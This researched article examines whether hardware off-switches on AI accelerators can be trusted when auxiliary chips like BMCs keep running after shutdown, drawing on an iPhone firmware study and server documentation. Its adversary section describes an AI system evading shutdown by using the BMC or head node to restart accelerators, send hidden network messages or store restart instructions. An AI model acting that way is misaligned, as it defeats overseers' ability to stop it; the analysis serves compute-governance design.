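# Can a hardware off-switch on AI chips be trusted if other chips keep running after shutdown?

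## What it means for a machine with many chips to be off

A hardware off-switch for AI is any mechanism that stops an accelerator from computing. An accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. Researchers in AI governance are interested in off-switches because chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that hardware is much easier to keep from people than data, algorithms or trained models, and lists remote enforcement through hardware among the tools a government might use.

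The accelerators are only some of the chips in an AI machine. Suppose someone orders the machine to stop. The accelerators halt and the operating system exits, but smaller chips on the same boards keep running their own software, and at least one of them can switch the rest back on. Whether the machine is off depends on what that person meant by "off".

### The parts of one machine

The *DGX B300 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a typical AI server, which weighs 168 kilograms and consumes 14.5 kilowatts. In simplified form, its twelve power supplies, each with its own cord, feed two lines. The larger line powers eight GPUs (the accelerators), two general-purpose Intel processors that run the operating system, and the memory. The smaller line powers a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that lets an administrator control the server remotely. The BMC can operate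 a switch on the larger line, but the smaller line has no switch.

The thick line and everything on it form a power domain, a part of a chip or board whose supply can be switched on or off separately. Real boards have many such domains, and software controls many of them. The UEFI Forum's *Power and Performance Management*, a chapter of the industry standard for power control by operating systems, gives an example in which a few lines of code turn on one domain and then wait ten milliseconds. The thin line carries standby power, which stays on while a machine is shut down but plugged in. NVIDIA warns its customers that the power button "DOES NOT completely turn off the system AC power", so they have to unplug the power cords to cut it completely.

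The BMC is one of many auxiliary chips, which are smaller processors that sit beside the main one and run their own software to handle radio, security, power or remote management. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimates that a system may contain "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers" with programmable firmware, the software stored for and run by a particular chip. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware sits in memory that keeps its contents without electricity. A malicious change to firmware can therefore survive a power cut.

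Several parties can command the power supply. The operating system can write a code for the desired power state to a control register and then set a bit that starts the shutdown sequence in hardware. A person can press the power button. An administrator can log in to the BMC from another building and choose power on, power off or a hard reset. In an iPhone, the equivalent part is a power management unit, which can turn on chips one at a time. All of these methods rely on circuits designed to respond to commands, and most also rely on firmware, whereas pulling the cord relies on neither.

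### Three things "it is off" can claim

A machine with many chips can be called "off" when no part has power, when no part runs code, or when no accelerator performs AI computation. The first condition guarantees the other two, because a chip cannot run without power, but neither of the others guarantees the first.

After an ordinary shutdown, a server's accelerators perform no AI computation, but its baseboard management controller (BMC) still runs code. *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, a Dell support notice, describes an example. Dell's management controller can show an inventory of the server while the server is off, but the inventory omits the board that carries the GPUs by design, which makes some firmware updates fail. Part of that board could still have current even when the board is missing from the inventory.

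A part can also have power without running code. Intel's datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors describes "soft off" as a state in which all power is shut off except for the logic needed to restart. A circuit that waits for a button press needs a little current but no program. The UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping* describes a sleeping state in which the processors execute no instructions but the memory stays powered and keeps its contents. The standard's rule about instructions concerns the main processors, so other microcontrollers on the board may still run code.

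A phone can also be partly off. Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) found in *Evil Never Sleeps* that when a user shuts down a recent iPhone, the main processor stops and the contactless payment chip loses power, but the Bluetooth chip keeps running a small program that helps the owner find the phone. If the phone instead shuts down because its battery is low, and the owner has set up a digital car key, a third radio chip has power but sleeps until the Bluetooth chip wakes it.

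An off-switch exists to stop AI computation, and that computation can stop while everything else in the machine stays on. Eight idle GPUs in a running server do no AI computation until someone gives them work. The computation can also be only partly stopped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed controls, describes a scheme from a RAND report in which a GPU without a valid permission falls back to 1% of its performance. Whether 1% counts as off depends on how many GPUs the owner has, because ten thousand GPUs at that rate can do as much work as a hundred at full performance.

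The claim that no part has power may not be strictly true even of an unplugged server. NVIDIA's guide includes disposal instructions for a lithium coin cell, which usually keeps a computer's clock running when the computer is unplugged. A coin cell can't power model training, so for practical purposes an unplugged server satisfies all three claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats unplugging a data centre as the trivial case, which an inspector could probably confirm from the site's power draw and knowledge of any generators there.

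None of the three claims includes a duration. The UEFI Forum calls soft off a "logical off", and the standard allows a button press or a remote start to return the machine to its working state. A server that is shut down and doing no AI computation may therefore be doing a great deal of it a minute later, if someone who controls the BMC restarts it. How long the machine stays off matters as much as when it stops, so anyone relying on an off-switch needs to know which parts can reverse the shutdown and who controls them.

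### Secure boot, roots of trust and attestation

If small chips stay on, it matters what software they run. A chip with secure boot checks its firmware's signature at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The maker signs each version with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The check establishes who released the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes, and it will not catch an attacker who takes over the program once it is running. It also protects only the chip that performs it. The main processor may run only signed software while a neighbouring chip runs whatever somebody has written into its memory. Classen and colleagues, for example, modified the Bluetooth firmware that an iPhone runs after shutdown.

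A root of trust is the small component whose correctness all later security checks depend on, often a short program in read-only memory. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) give a three-stage example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that chooses and starts an operating system, before the bootloader runs. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. No stage measures the read-only code, so an outside party, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. A fault in that code makes every later measurement unreliable.

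Attestation is a signed report by a device about its identity and the software it runs. Unlike secure boot, which blocks bad firmware, attestation leaves the decision to whoever receives the report. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* makes a related distinction for servers between "secured boot" and "measured boot", which records what started. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the device produces evidence, a verifier compares it with reference values, and a third party acts on the result. For a device made of several parts, they require an appraisal of all the parts, so a flawless report from a GPU is not evidence about the BMC next to it.

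A chip without power cannot sign an attestation that it is off. If a regulator wants a signed statement that the accelerators in a server have stopped, another chip in that server must stay on to produce it, and the regulator must trust that chip. Removing every always-on chip would remove a place for malicious code to hide, but it would also remove a source of evidence that the accelerators have stopped.

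### Stop signals and expiring permission

Off-switches come in two basic designs. In the first, the accelerator runs until it receives a stop signal, such as a power-off command sent through a BMC. In the second, the accelerator stops unless it keeps receiving permission, usually in the form of a licence, a signed message that expires. Engineers call the second design a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

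If the message gets lost, a machine that waits for a stop signal keeps running, while one that needs permission to run stops. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses expiring permission because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also separates the two designs, putting embedded off-switches that need periodic authorisation in one category and remote disablement in another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" in which the permission covers a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a large training run cannot finish without a renewal from outside.

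Expiring permission can stop honest users' chips when the network fails. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to deliver the next one by satellite link or by carrying a storage device to the site. But such a licence also lets a chip run for days after the authority has decided to stop it. A designer can combine expiring licences with a stop signal, which works at once if it arrives.

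A stop signal generally reaches the accelerator through an auxiliary chip, and whoever controls that chip can drop the signal or undo it later with a power-on command. With expiring permission, an auxiliary chip may still carry the licences, but it has no key to make them. Petrie treats everything outside the licence-checking circuits as untrusted, including the small on-chip processor that would pass the messages along. The worst an attacker who takes over that processor could do to the off-switch should be to block valid licences, which would stop the accelerator. Restarting the machine doesn't help the attacker either, because in Petrie's design the allowance resets to zero each time the chip powers on. This only works if the check is in the accelerator's own logic, because putting it in a separate chip's firmware would make the off-switch depend on that chip again.

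Birkholz and colleagues describe an established mechanism similar to the deadman's switch. Some malware blocks security updates by preventing a device from rebooting. The safeguard is a small chip that stays on in a protected part of the device. Its timer forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the system is healthy.

### Three adversaries

How much an always-on chip matters depends on who is trying to defeat the off-switch.

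One adversary is an owner who has obtained accelerators by smuggling, theft or diversion and keeps them out of an authority's reach. Petrie's main case is a secret project with about a billion dollars and substantial hardware expertise that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips without anyone noticing. The harder case is a state that unlocks them openly and may have helped design or make them. Such an owner wants the accelerators to keep computing and controls their power supply, so it doesn't need a chip that survives shutdown. An auxiliary chip is useful to the owner as a target if it enforces the off-switch by holding the licence check, the clock or the authority to cut power, because the owner can then attack one small chip instead of the thousands of licence-checking circuits that Petrie would build into each accelerator.

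An outside intruder who breaks in over a network has no access to the building and loses any foothold on the disks if the owner wipes them. A chip that stays on and keeps its own firmware gives the intruder somewhere to remain. Regenscheid warns of attackers who plant persistent malware in firmware to disrupt operations or extract data, and of others who want to leave a machine unusable. The second kind could use an off-switch as a weapon, and a switch that reliably stops accelerators on a forged order would fail its owner as badly as one that never works. Petrie therefore requires that nobody be able to exploit the licence-checking circuits to block legitimate use or secretly leak data.

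The third adversary is an AI system running on the machine that someone is trying to switch off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that export controls and licensing assume the threat is unauthorised misuse, and that this assumption fails when the AI's intent diverges from the user's. It calls for hardware limits that no software, including system software, can bypass. An AI system cannot physically alter the machine or plug it back in, so it acts through whatever software privileges it has or can acquire. It could not move to the BMC, which is far too small to hold a large model, but it could use the BMC to turn the accelerators back on, send messages over a network port that the main operating system does not control, or store instructions for a later restart. NVIDIA's guide shows administrators how to change the BMC's network settings from the server's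 own operating system, and a program with administrator rights could do the same.

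## Which iPhone chips run after shutdown, and what researchers showed

Apple had documented only part of what an iPhone's radio chips do after shutdown. In May 2022, Classen and three colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany published what they believe was the first analysis of the undocumented part. They studied phones up to the iPhone 13 and operating system versions up to iOS 15. They read the logs that iOS writes until the last moment before shutdown, recorded the Bluetooth signals of phones that were off, examined the radio chips' firmware, and traced the wiring on leaked circuit diagrams that phone repairers share.

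The researchers use "low-power mode" to mean the state in which these chips run without iOS. It is unrelated to the battery-saving setting that turns the battery icon yellow while iOS keeps running. A phone in this state does not react to taps or shaking, and its owner would consider it off.

### How a radio chip outlives the operating system

The Bluetooth chip stays on for Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. When the owner confirms a shutdown, iOS ends its own Bluetooth software and resets the chip. It then sends the chip parameters that set what to broadcast, how often to change the broadcast and when to stop. The last instruction closes the channel between the chip and iOS, and the chip starts a small program that runs without the main processor. The power management unit keeps the chip powered while iOS shuts down, and from then on no part of iOS supervises the chip.

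Apple did not need a new kind of chip to keep Bluetooth running after shutdown. Broadcom made the Bluetooth chips in these phones, and its chips can either handle Bluetooth for a larger computer or work alone, for example in a wireless temperature sensor.

Whether an iPhone's Bluetooth chip runs after shutdown depends on firmware as well as hardware. The 2020 iPhone SE has the same Bluetooth chip as the iPhone 11, and its power management unit could keep that chip running, but its iOS 15.2 firmware lacked the program that runs after shutdown. Classen and colleagues could not tell whether Apple had left the program out deliberately or had not finished it. Two phones with the same Bluetooth chip can therefore behave differently after shutdown, and a software update could change how either one behaves.

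The power button connects to the power management unit too, so it works when iOS is not running. Pressing it after an ordinary shutdown starts the phone, but after a low-battery shutdown it only shows a fixed picture for a few seconds, listing the features still available.

Some of the test phones also started without anyone pressing the button. If the owner shut the phone down with a charging cable attached and removed the cable later, it booted after a couple of hours. The researchers saw this on two iPhone 12s and an iPhone 13 with Find My enabled, but never on an iPhone 12 with iOS 14, which did not have Find My after shutdown. This was a bug and involved no attacker, but a phone could run for hours without its owner knowing it was on.

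### What stays on depends on how the phone shut down

In the body of their paper, Classen and colleagues show that which iPhone radio chips keep running after shutdown depends on whether the owner turned the phone off or the battery ran out. The abstract lists three chips together as running "after power off", so it can be read as saying that all three run in both cases. Tom's Guide's *iPhone malware could work even when the phone is off* gives this usual summary of the study, saying the three chips run for up to 24 hours after either kind of shutdown.

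The chips that can run after shutdown are the Bluetooth chip, the near-field communication (NFC) chip, which handles contactless payments over a few centimetres, and the ultra-wideband chip, which measures the distance to another device. The table covers the iPhone 11, 12 and 13 with iOS 15.

| Chip | After the owner switches the phone off | After the battery runs low | Firmware protection |
|---|---|---|---|
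| Bluetooth | On for up to 24 hours, for Find My | On for about 5 hours, for Find My and car keys | Neither signed nor encrypted |
| NFC | Off | On for up to 5 hours, if the owner has set up an Express card | Signed and encrypted |
| Ultra-wideband | No known use | Asleep until the Bluetooth chip wakes it, if the owner has set up a car key | Signed, not encrypted |

The NFC feature is the oldest. NFCW's *Apple adds support for Express Card NFC transactions* (2018) reported it, based on the security guide Apple published with iOS 12. Normally the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, approves a payment only after the owner uses a fingerprint, face scan or passcode. Express Mode skips that step for cards the owner has chosen, such as a travel card, so anyone holding the phone can use them. The NFC chip can then complete a transaction without iOS or the Secure Enclave, which lets a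 traveller with a flat battery still get through the ticket gate. Apple does not offer this after a deliberate shutdown.

Digital car keys use the other two chips, Bluetooth and ultra-wideband, after shutdown. Thieves can defeat older wireless keys by relaying the signal between a car and a key that is far away. The newer standard, Digital Car Key 3.0, connects and authenticates over Bluetooth, then uses ultra-wideband to check that the phone is close to the car.

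The evidence for the car-key mode is weaker than for the others. No car that supported the new standard was on sale at the time, so the researchers reconstructed the mode from firmware, logs, wiring and an Apple presentation, without seeing a phone open a car. They also found log entries of the ultra-wideband chip attempting to enter low-power mode at power-off, so its state after a deliberate shutdown is less certain than that of the NFC chip, for which Apple has published a clear rule.

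### Why 24 hours in one case and 5 in the other

A lost iPhone with no internet connection can still broadcast a public key over Bluetooth. A public key is a number that anyone can use to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read the message. Another Apple device that passes by encrypts its own approximate location with the public key and uploads the result, which Apple cannot read. The lost phone's owner then downloads and decrypts it.

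A phone that always broadcast the same key would be easy for strangers to follow, so an iPhone changes its key every 15 minutes. iOS derives the whole sequence from a master key, which stays in the owner's keychain, the encrypted store for passwords and other secrets. The Bluetooth chip never receives the master key and so cannot produce new keys after shutdown. Instead, iOS gives it a fixed stock of 96 before it shuts down:

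96 keys × 15 minutes = 1,440 minutes = 24 hours

After an iPhone's owner switches it off, its chip can broadcast for 24 hours, until it has used all 96 of its keys. Classen and colleagues found that the broadcasts stop after slightly more than 5 hours if the phone shuts down because its battery is low. By then the chip has used about 21 keys, but the phone has to switch off completely before the battery drains so far that it is damaged.

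The 24-hour limit is set in software. At shutdown, iOS passes the chip the number of keys and the time between key changes. The researchers suggest that Apple could lengthen the period, for example by loading more keys or changing the key only once every 24 hours. The logs showed only 80 keys because iOS cuts off long log entries, and the researchers later established that the true number was 96.

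They also found that the feature could fail without warning. On a phone with iOS 15.0.1, the shutdown screen sometimes indicated that Find My would stay active when the setup had failed. This error leaves a phone less active than its owner expects, while malware would make it more active. In both cases, the owner has only the screen to check, and it turns off before the chip starts running the feature.

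### The chip with the longest running time had the weakest protection

A maker can encrypt firmware as well as sign it. Encryption makes an attack slower to prepare because it hides the program from people looking for mistakes in it, but it does not by itself establish who wrote the program.

The NFC chip checked signatures and its firmware was encrypted. A security researcher who had found a flaw in the start-up code of a very similar chip from the same maker, NXP, then tried to attack one of the chips Apple uses. That chip has different start-up code, and the attempt failed. The ultra-wideband chip also checked signatures, but its firmware was readable, so Classen and colleagues could see car-key support being added from one version to the next.

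The Bluetooth chip had no secure boot, so it had no root of trust for checking the firmware it loaded. It also ran the longest of the three chips and was the only one with a known job after a deliberate shutdown. Apple could have done better, since the Apple Watch already used a different Bluetooth chip that supported secure boot. The researchers' explanation is that functionality drove the design of these features and that nobody considered threats outside the intended uses.

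On these phones, the Bluetooth chip was wired to the secure element, a hardened chip that stores secrets for payments and digital keys and responds to requests without revealing those secrets. The Bluetooth chip's weak protection therefore mattered more than it would have if the chip could reach only its own antenna.

The secure element sits inside the NFC chip. It holds a separate small program for each card or key, and each program's secrets stay within that program. During a contactless payment, the secure element's response goes out over the air without passing through iOS. An attacker who has taken over iOS therefore cannot simply copy the owner's cards. As a further safeguard, the secure element stores a replaceable identifier instead of a payment card's details.

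A car key has to work when iOS is off, and both Bluetooth and ultra-wideband need secret material to run the protocol. From the iPhone 11 onwards, Apple therefore wired the secure element directly to both chips. As in the payment design, the secrets bypass iOS. But the Bluetooth chip's firmware is unsigned, so someone who controls iOS can change it and use the chip to send requests to the secure element. This gives iOS indirect access that the designers meant to prevent.

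It is unknown how much an attacker could do with that route. Apple has not published what the extra connections allow or what limits it intended for them. Classen and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the secure element still meets the same security standard. They cite earlier work in which a malicious app with access to a phone's secure element could relay payments to another place, abusing the secrets without extracting them. Formal security evaluations of the NXP parts, however, had found no exploitable weaknesses. Some of the same researchers had also shown, in separate work on recent iPhones, that code on the Bluetooth chip could take over the neighbouring Wi-Fi chip. An attack from one small chip to the next was therefore possible in practice, though nobody had carried one out against the secure element.

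### What the experiment demonstrated

To change the Bluetooth firmware, the researchers needed full control of iOS, which requires a jailbreak, a modification that removes Apple's restrictions. In January 2022 no jailbreak existed for iOS 15.2, so they altered the Bluetooth firmware from that version and loaded it onto two phones they could jailbreak because they ran older software, an iPhone 12 with iOS 14.2.1 and an iPhone SE (2020) with iOS 14.8. Both Bluetooth chips accepted the altered firmware. The two phones covered three generations, because the SE has the same Bluetooth chip as the iPhone 11, and the iPhone 12 has the same one as the iPhone 13.

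This is solid evidence that the chips did not check who wrote their firmware. Schneier's *iPhone Malware that Operates Even When the Phone Is Turned Off* describes the work as a demonstration of malware that works when the phone is fully shut down, which slightly overstates the experiment. Neither test phone had a version of iOS that supports Find My after shutdown, and the researchers' paper describes no trial in which a malicious program ran on a phone that was off. The researchers instead make a strong inference from the design that one could. Apple's after-shutdown program is part of the same unprotected firmware, they had worked out how it schedules its tasks, and an attacker who can change the rest of the firmware can change that program too.

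In the attack Classen and colleagues describe, the attacker changes the firmware while the phone is on and iOS is under the attacker's control, and the altered program keeps running after the owner shuts the phone down. ITPro's *Researchers demonstrate how to install malware on iPhone after it's switched off* wrongly places the installation after shutdown. Classen and colleagues call the required access "a strong precondition". Anyone who has it can already read messages and follow the phone's location while the phone is on, so the attack adds only the hours when the owner believes the phone is off. PhoneArena's *A powered-off iPhone is hacker's gold, research shows*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, noted that most people have little reason to worry about that. A journalist who switches off a phone before meeting a source has more reason to worry, because commercial spyware such as Pegasus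 can obtain the access the attack requires.

An attacker might also reach the chip by radio, without first controlling iOS. Researchers had previously found flaws that allow this in the same series of Bluetooth chips. The car-key program is more exposed than the Find My program because it receives data, while Find My only transmits and gives an outsider almost nothing to attack. The study did not demonstrate such an attack on a phone in low-power mode.

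The researchers give a modest example of malware. An altered program could send the owner's Find My broadcasts as usual and add others that let the attacker locate the phone without the owner noticing. The researchers did not extract a card, a car key or any other secret from the secure element.

The researchers also ruled out a hidden microphone. Sound on an iPhone passes through the always-on processor, a coprocessor that monitors for events while the main processor sleeps. Despite its name, it uses too much energy to run in low-power mode, so speech can't reach a radio chip. The Wi-Fi and cellular chips, however, both connect to the power management unit and could in principle run alone after shutdown, although Apple did not use them that way in 2022.

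Secure boot on the Bluetooth chip would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but not a second one. The chip receives its parameters from iOS at every shutdown, so an attacker who controls iOS at that moment can supply different ones. Properly signed firmware would then apply the attacker's settings, which could, for instance, let the attacker trace some of the broadcasts while the owner still saw a recent location in Find My. Classen and colleagues considered this unimportant as long as an attacker could replace the firmware, but expected it to matter once Apple had prevented that. Likewise, for any auxiliary chip that receives commands from a main processor, a valid firmware signature is not evidence that the commands were legitimate.

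### Why owners could not detect the mode or remove it

Even on an iPhone that nobody has tampered with, iOS gives the owner no way to check whether the Bluetooth chip did anything unusual while the phone was off. The programs that run after shutdown can write logs, and iOS collects some of them from the ultra-wideband chip when the phone next starts. But these logs are for Apple's developers, and the owner cannot read them without a jailbreak.

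Battery drain is also unlikely to alert the owner to a radio chip that stays on after shutdown, because a single radio chip uses so little power. It would be more noticeable with an older trick, which the US National Security Agency used on smart televisions, of faking a shutdown by turning off only the screen. On a phone, that would leave the main processor running and using power.

The remaining option is to take measurements from outside the phone. In 2016, the hardware designer Bunnie Huang and the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden designed a device that attaches to an iPhone 6's circuit board and monitors the wires to its radio chips. Classen and colleagues think such a device would detect malware in low-power mode, but it would need a redesign for newer phones. Since the iPhone 11, Apple has soldered the main board together in two layers, which makes the wires harder to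 reach without damage. An owner can also put the phone in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals, though small holes and gaps can let a lot of the signal through.

Owners can easily turn the feature off, but only through software. They could decline Find My on the shutdown screen each time, and from iOS 15.3 this required the passcode, to stop thieves from turning it off. But the phone's circuits can power a radio chip separately, so even if Apple removed every after-shutdown feature from iOS, an attacker with control of the system could still activate the mode on phones already sold.

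For this reason the researchers recommend that Apple add a physical switch that disconnects the battery. They cite Apple's laptops as a precedent. Closing the lid of a recent MacBook cuts off the microphone through fixed logic that no software or firmware can override, according to Apple's January 2026 security guide. A battery switch would give a journalist the same kind of assurance about the whole phone. It would also let a thief quickly make a stolen phone untraceable, which Find My after shutdown exists to prevent, so Apple would have to choose between protecting the journalist and protecting the owner of a stolen phone. The researchers sent Apple the paper before publication, and Apple had no comments on its contents.

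### Later iPhones and Android phones

Apple's rules for cards are the same as in 2022. In its January 2026 guide, Apple still says that Express Cards don't work after the user shuts the iPhone down normally. On its support pages, it says that some cards, passes and keys can work on power reserve for up to five hours.

How long Find My runs after shutdown is less clear. Apple's product page, *Find My*, now advertises that some devices can send their location for up to 24 hours after they "have been turned off or have low battery life", without separating the two cases. Either Apple has extended the low-battery period since the researchers measured about 5 hours, or "up to" covers both figures; a new measurement would settle it. According to Apple's *Find My & Privacy*, a notice dated December 2025, the network can find supported devices even after someone has erased them. Owners can remove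 a phone from the network in its settings, but this is again a software control.

The Bluetooth chips have changed more. With the iPhone 17 in 2025, Apple began to replace Broadcom's parts with its own wireless chip, the N1 (TechInsights, *Apple N1 Wi-Fi 7/BT 6.0/Thread Combo SoC Floorplan Analysis*, 2025). The iPhone 18 Pro also uses the N1, along with Apple's own cellular modem, the C2 (Apple, 2026). One advantage of the N1 is that Apple can update the chip's firmware without waiting for Broadcom, according to heise online's *Apple's new N1 chip at Broadcom level*.

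The main finding of 2022, that the Bluetooth chip accepted unsigned firmware, concerned Broadcom's chips and may not apply to the N1. Apple designs both the N1 and the operating system, so it is well placed to add a signature check, but nobody appears to have published a study of whether it did. Apple's security guide includes the cellular modem's firmware, but not Bluetooth firmware, in its examples of the iPhone start-up software that Apple signs, and that list may not be complete. If the N1 does have secure boot, the attack to examine is the one that uses altered parameters.

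Google has since built a similar feature into its Pixel phones. When Google launched its finding network for Android in April 2024, Android Authority (2024) reported that Pixel 8 owners could locate their phones after switching them off or running down the battery, thanks to what Google called "specialized Pixel hardware". According to Android Authority, the Pixel 8 reserved some power for its Bluetooth chip. Most other Android phones could not be located this way because their Bluetooth chips could not receive power after the operating system shut the phone down.

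On those other phones, malware on the Bluetooth chip would stop at shutdown because the wiring left the chip without power. No setting could give an iPhone owner that assurance. The group of phones wired this way may be shrinking. Google said in 2024 that it was working with chipmakers and phone manufacturers to make switched-off phones findable on more premium models, and it turned the feature on by default in the next generation, according to Android Authority's *Pixel 9 series supports Find My Device's ability to locate switched-off devices* (2024). Google now lists the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 series among the phones its network can find for several hours after shutdown.

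## Which chips in an AI server run after shutdown

When an administrator shuts down an AI server without unplugging it, the accelerators lose power but the baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps running. Other chips, such as network processors and the controller on the accelerator board, may also stay on, depending on the board. Manufacturers document this unevenly.

### What has power in a server that is plugged in but off

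NVIDIA's documentation is clearest on its GB200 and GB300 systems, which fill a whole rack. Each compute tray in the rack is a server with two general-purpose processors and four GPUs. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* describes primary power, which feeds the processors and GPUs, and standby power, which feeds the BMC and "low-level components". Turning off primary power therefore stops the GPUs completely, whatever firmware they hold.

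The eight-GPU DGX B300 behaves similarly. Its power light flashes once a second when the server is in standby and the BMC has started, and stays lit when the server is on. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server cannot start, but NVIDIA says the BMC is still available.

NVIDIA does not name the low-level components. Its firmware listing for one GB200 tray has 33 entries, including network cards, programmable logic chips and several small chips that act as roots of trust for neighbouring components. Programmable logic chips often control the order in which a board's other parts receive power, so some of them probably run on standby too.

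The controller on the accelerator board is the hardest chip to classify, because the manuals do not make clear whether it keeps its power after shutdown. NVIDIA supplies server makers with HGX boards, which come with the GPUs installed and have their own management controller, the HMC. In the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server one step older than the B300, the HMC is on the tray with the GPUs and the BMC is on the tray with the general-purpose processors, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX GB200 (2025) explains that the two controllers together let operators manage a compute tray remotely.

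It is also uncertain whether network processors keep running after shutdown. The BlueField-3 is a network card containing a small computer with its own operating system, which can handle storage, security and network traffic in place of the server's main processors. NVIDIA lists the card as having 32 gigabytes of memory and a built-in BMC. A DGX B300 and a GB200 tray each have two of these cards.

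| Part | Job | After shutdown, with the server plugged in |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | AI computation | No power in GB200 and GB300 trays |
| General-purpose processors | Run the operating system | No power in GB200 and GB300 trays |
| BMC | Remote control of the server | Running |
| HMC | Management of the accelerator board | Not clearly documented |
| BlueField-3 | Network, storage and security tasks | Depends on the board |
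| BlueField-3's own BMC | Remote control of the BlueField-3 | Not clearly documented |

A rack adds more machines to keep track of. Besides its 18 compute trays, a GB200 rack has nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs to one another. Administrators start the switch trays separately, before the compute trays, so shutting down every compute tray does not by itself shut down the switches. Each switch tray has a BMC, and each compute tray has a BMC, an HMC and two BlueField BMCs:

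(18 × 4) + 9 = 81 management controllers, for 72 GPUs

The power supplies may contain a few more chips that run after shutdown. HPE, which sells servers for the same type of rack, lists a management controller in each power shelf, the unit that converts mains electricity for the rack.

### Why the answer depends on the board

Dell's management screen does not list the H100 accelerator board while the server is off. The HMC may have no power then, or it may have power but Dell's controller does not query it. Dell's advice to turn the server on before updating the board's firmware is consistent with both explanations.

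Supermicro is more definite about one of its servers, the SYS-822GS-NB3RT. A customer needed a BlueField-3 to remain fully operational after the host, the main part of the server, had shut down. Supermicro replied that this was not possible because the server cannot control power to the card's slot separately and has no fans that run on standby. The lack of standby fans would be a problem for any powerful chip, since a network processor produces far more heat than a BMC. A server has to be designed to keep such a chip running after shutdown, and the customer's question suggests that some operators want this.

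The BlueField-3 can also be shut down separately from the host. According to NVIDIA's *Reset Control*, part of a 2024 version of the manual for the card's BMC, shutting down the card's operating system puts its processor into a low-power standby state, but the processor "cannot be fully powered off" this way. This does not contradict Supermicro, because NVIDIA's instructions are for a card that still has power.

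Even without tampering, an administrator who then checks whether the network processor is off gets two different answers. One management interface reports the processor's power state as "Paused", while the other reports "Chassis power is on". The first also gives the processor's status as "StandbyOffline", which fits a processor that has stopped its operating system but still draws current. The second shows the operating system's state only through a separate command.

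### What a BMC can do while the host is off

The BMC's usual power commands can force the host off, but the one that matters most for an off-switch turns it back on.

GB200 trays have a stronger remote command that imitates unplugging the power cord and plugging it back in. It also interrupts standby power, so the BMC goes down for a few minutes. The BMC then starts again, while the host stays off until someone turns it on. The command can restart every chip in the tray, but it cannot keep the BMC off.

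Even a real power cut may not keep a server off. The BMC stores a setting for what the server does when electricity returns, and NVIDIA lists three options: stay off, return to the previous state, or always turn on. With the third option, a server that an inspector disconnected at the breaker would start by itself when somebody reconnected it. Anyone with administrator rights on the BMC can change the setting in advance.

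A BMC can also open a remote keyboard and screen, attach remote storage, and view or erase the server's event logs. Some of these functions are useful only when the host is on, but the BMC can turn the host on.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* states that administrators can use BMCs to install firmware even when systems are off, but NVIDIA's manuals for particular machines are more restrictive. A GB200 tray must be running its operating system before anyone can update the GPUs' firmware, and NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* says a DGX B200 must be on before anyone updates the components on its motherboard tray. So a BMC probably cannot rewrite a GPU's firmware while the GPU has no power. This gives limited protection, since an intruder who controls the BMC could start the server and wait for it to boot.

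Signature checks are a better obstacle to tampering. The DGX B300 installs only firmware with a valid signature, whereas the Bluetooth chip in the iPhone study accepted firmware without one. GB200 trays also have hardware write protection that blocks changes to critical components, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on after each update. But the administrator turns it on and off through the BMC, so it protects better against accidents and outsiders than against someone who already has full rights on the BMC.

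An intruder may be able to turn on a rack's compute trays without breaking into any BMC. The BMCs share a management network, and a central computer called the head node has access to all of them. An administrator on the head node can turn on every compute tray in a group with one command. An AI system that acquired administrator rights there could do the same, using the normal functions of NVIDIA's management software.

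### How well BMC firmware withstands attack

NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware that is common in data-centre servers. Without access to the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities, ranging from careless password handling to memory-management errors. They wrote nine working exploits to test how serious the flaws were. At least one flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in.

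The firmware also lacked protections that have been standard in ordinary operating systems for years, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory. These protections make bugs harder to exploit. The researchers wrote that without them, the exploit was not difficult to develop.

They then used the BMC to get into the host's operating system on their test machine, without a username or password for it. They also confirmed that the BMC could change the host's settings to disable secure boot. The machine was not well defended, since its disk was unencrypted and secure boot was already off. Still, the test showed that someone who controls a BMC can control what the server runs the next time it starts.

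The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports, and AMI worked on patches for its customers. But owners often postpone BMC updates, and a patch doesn't help a server until someone installs it. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* mentions an earlier attack on HP servers that used a flaw HP had fixed four years before.

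That article is mainly about two newer flaws in Supermicro's BMCs. The security company Binarly found that the flaws let attackers install malicious firmware that is very hard to remove, and one of its researchers told Ars Technica that the affected servers include some in AI data centres.

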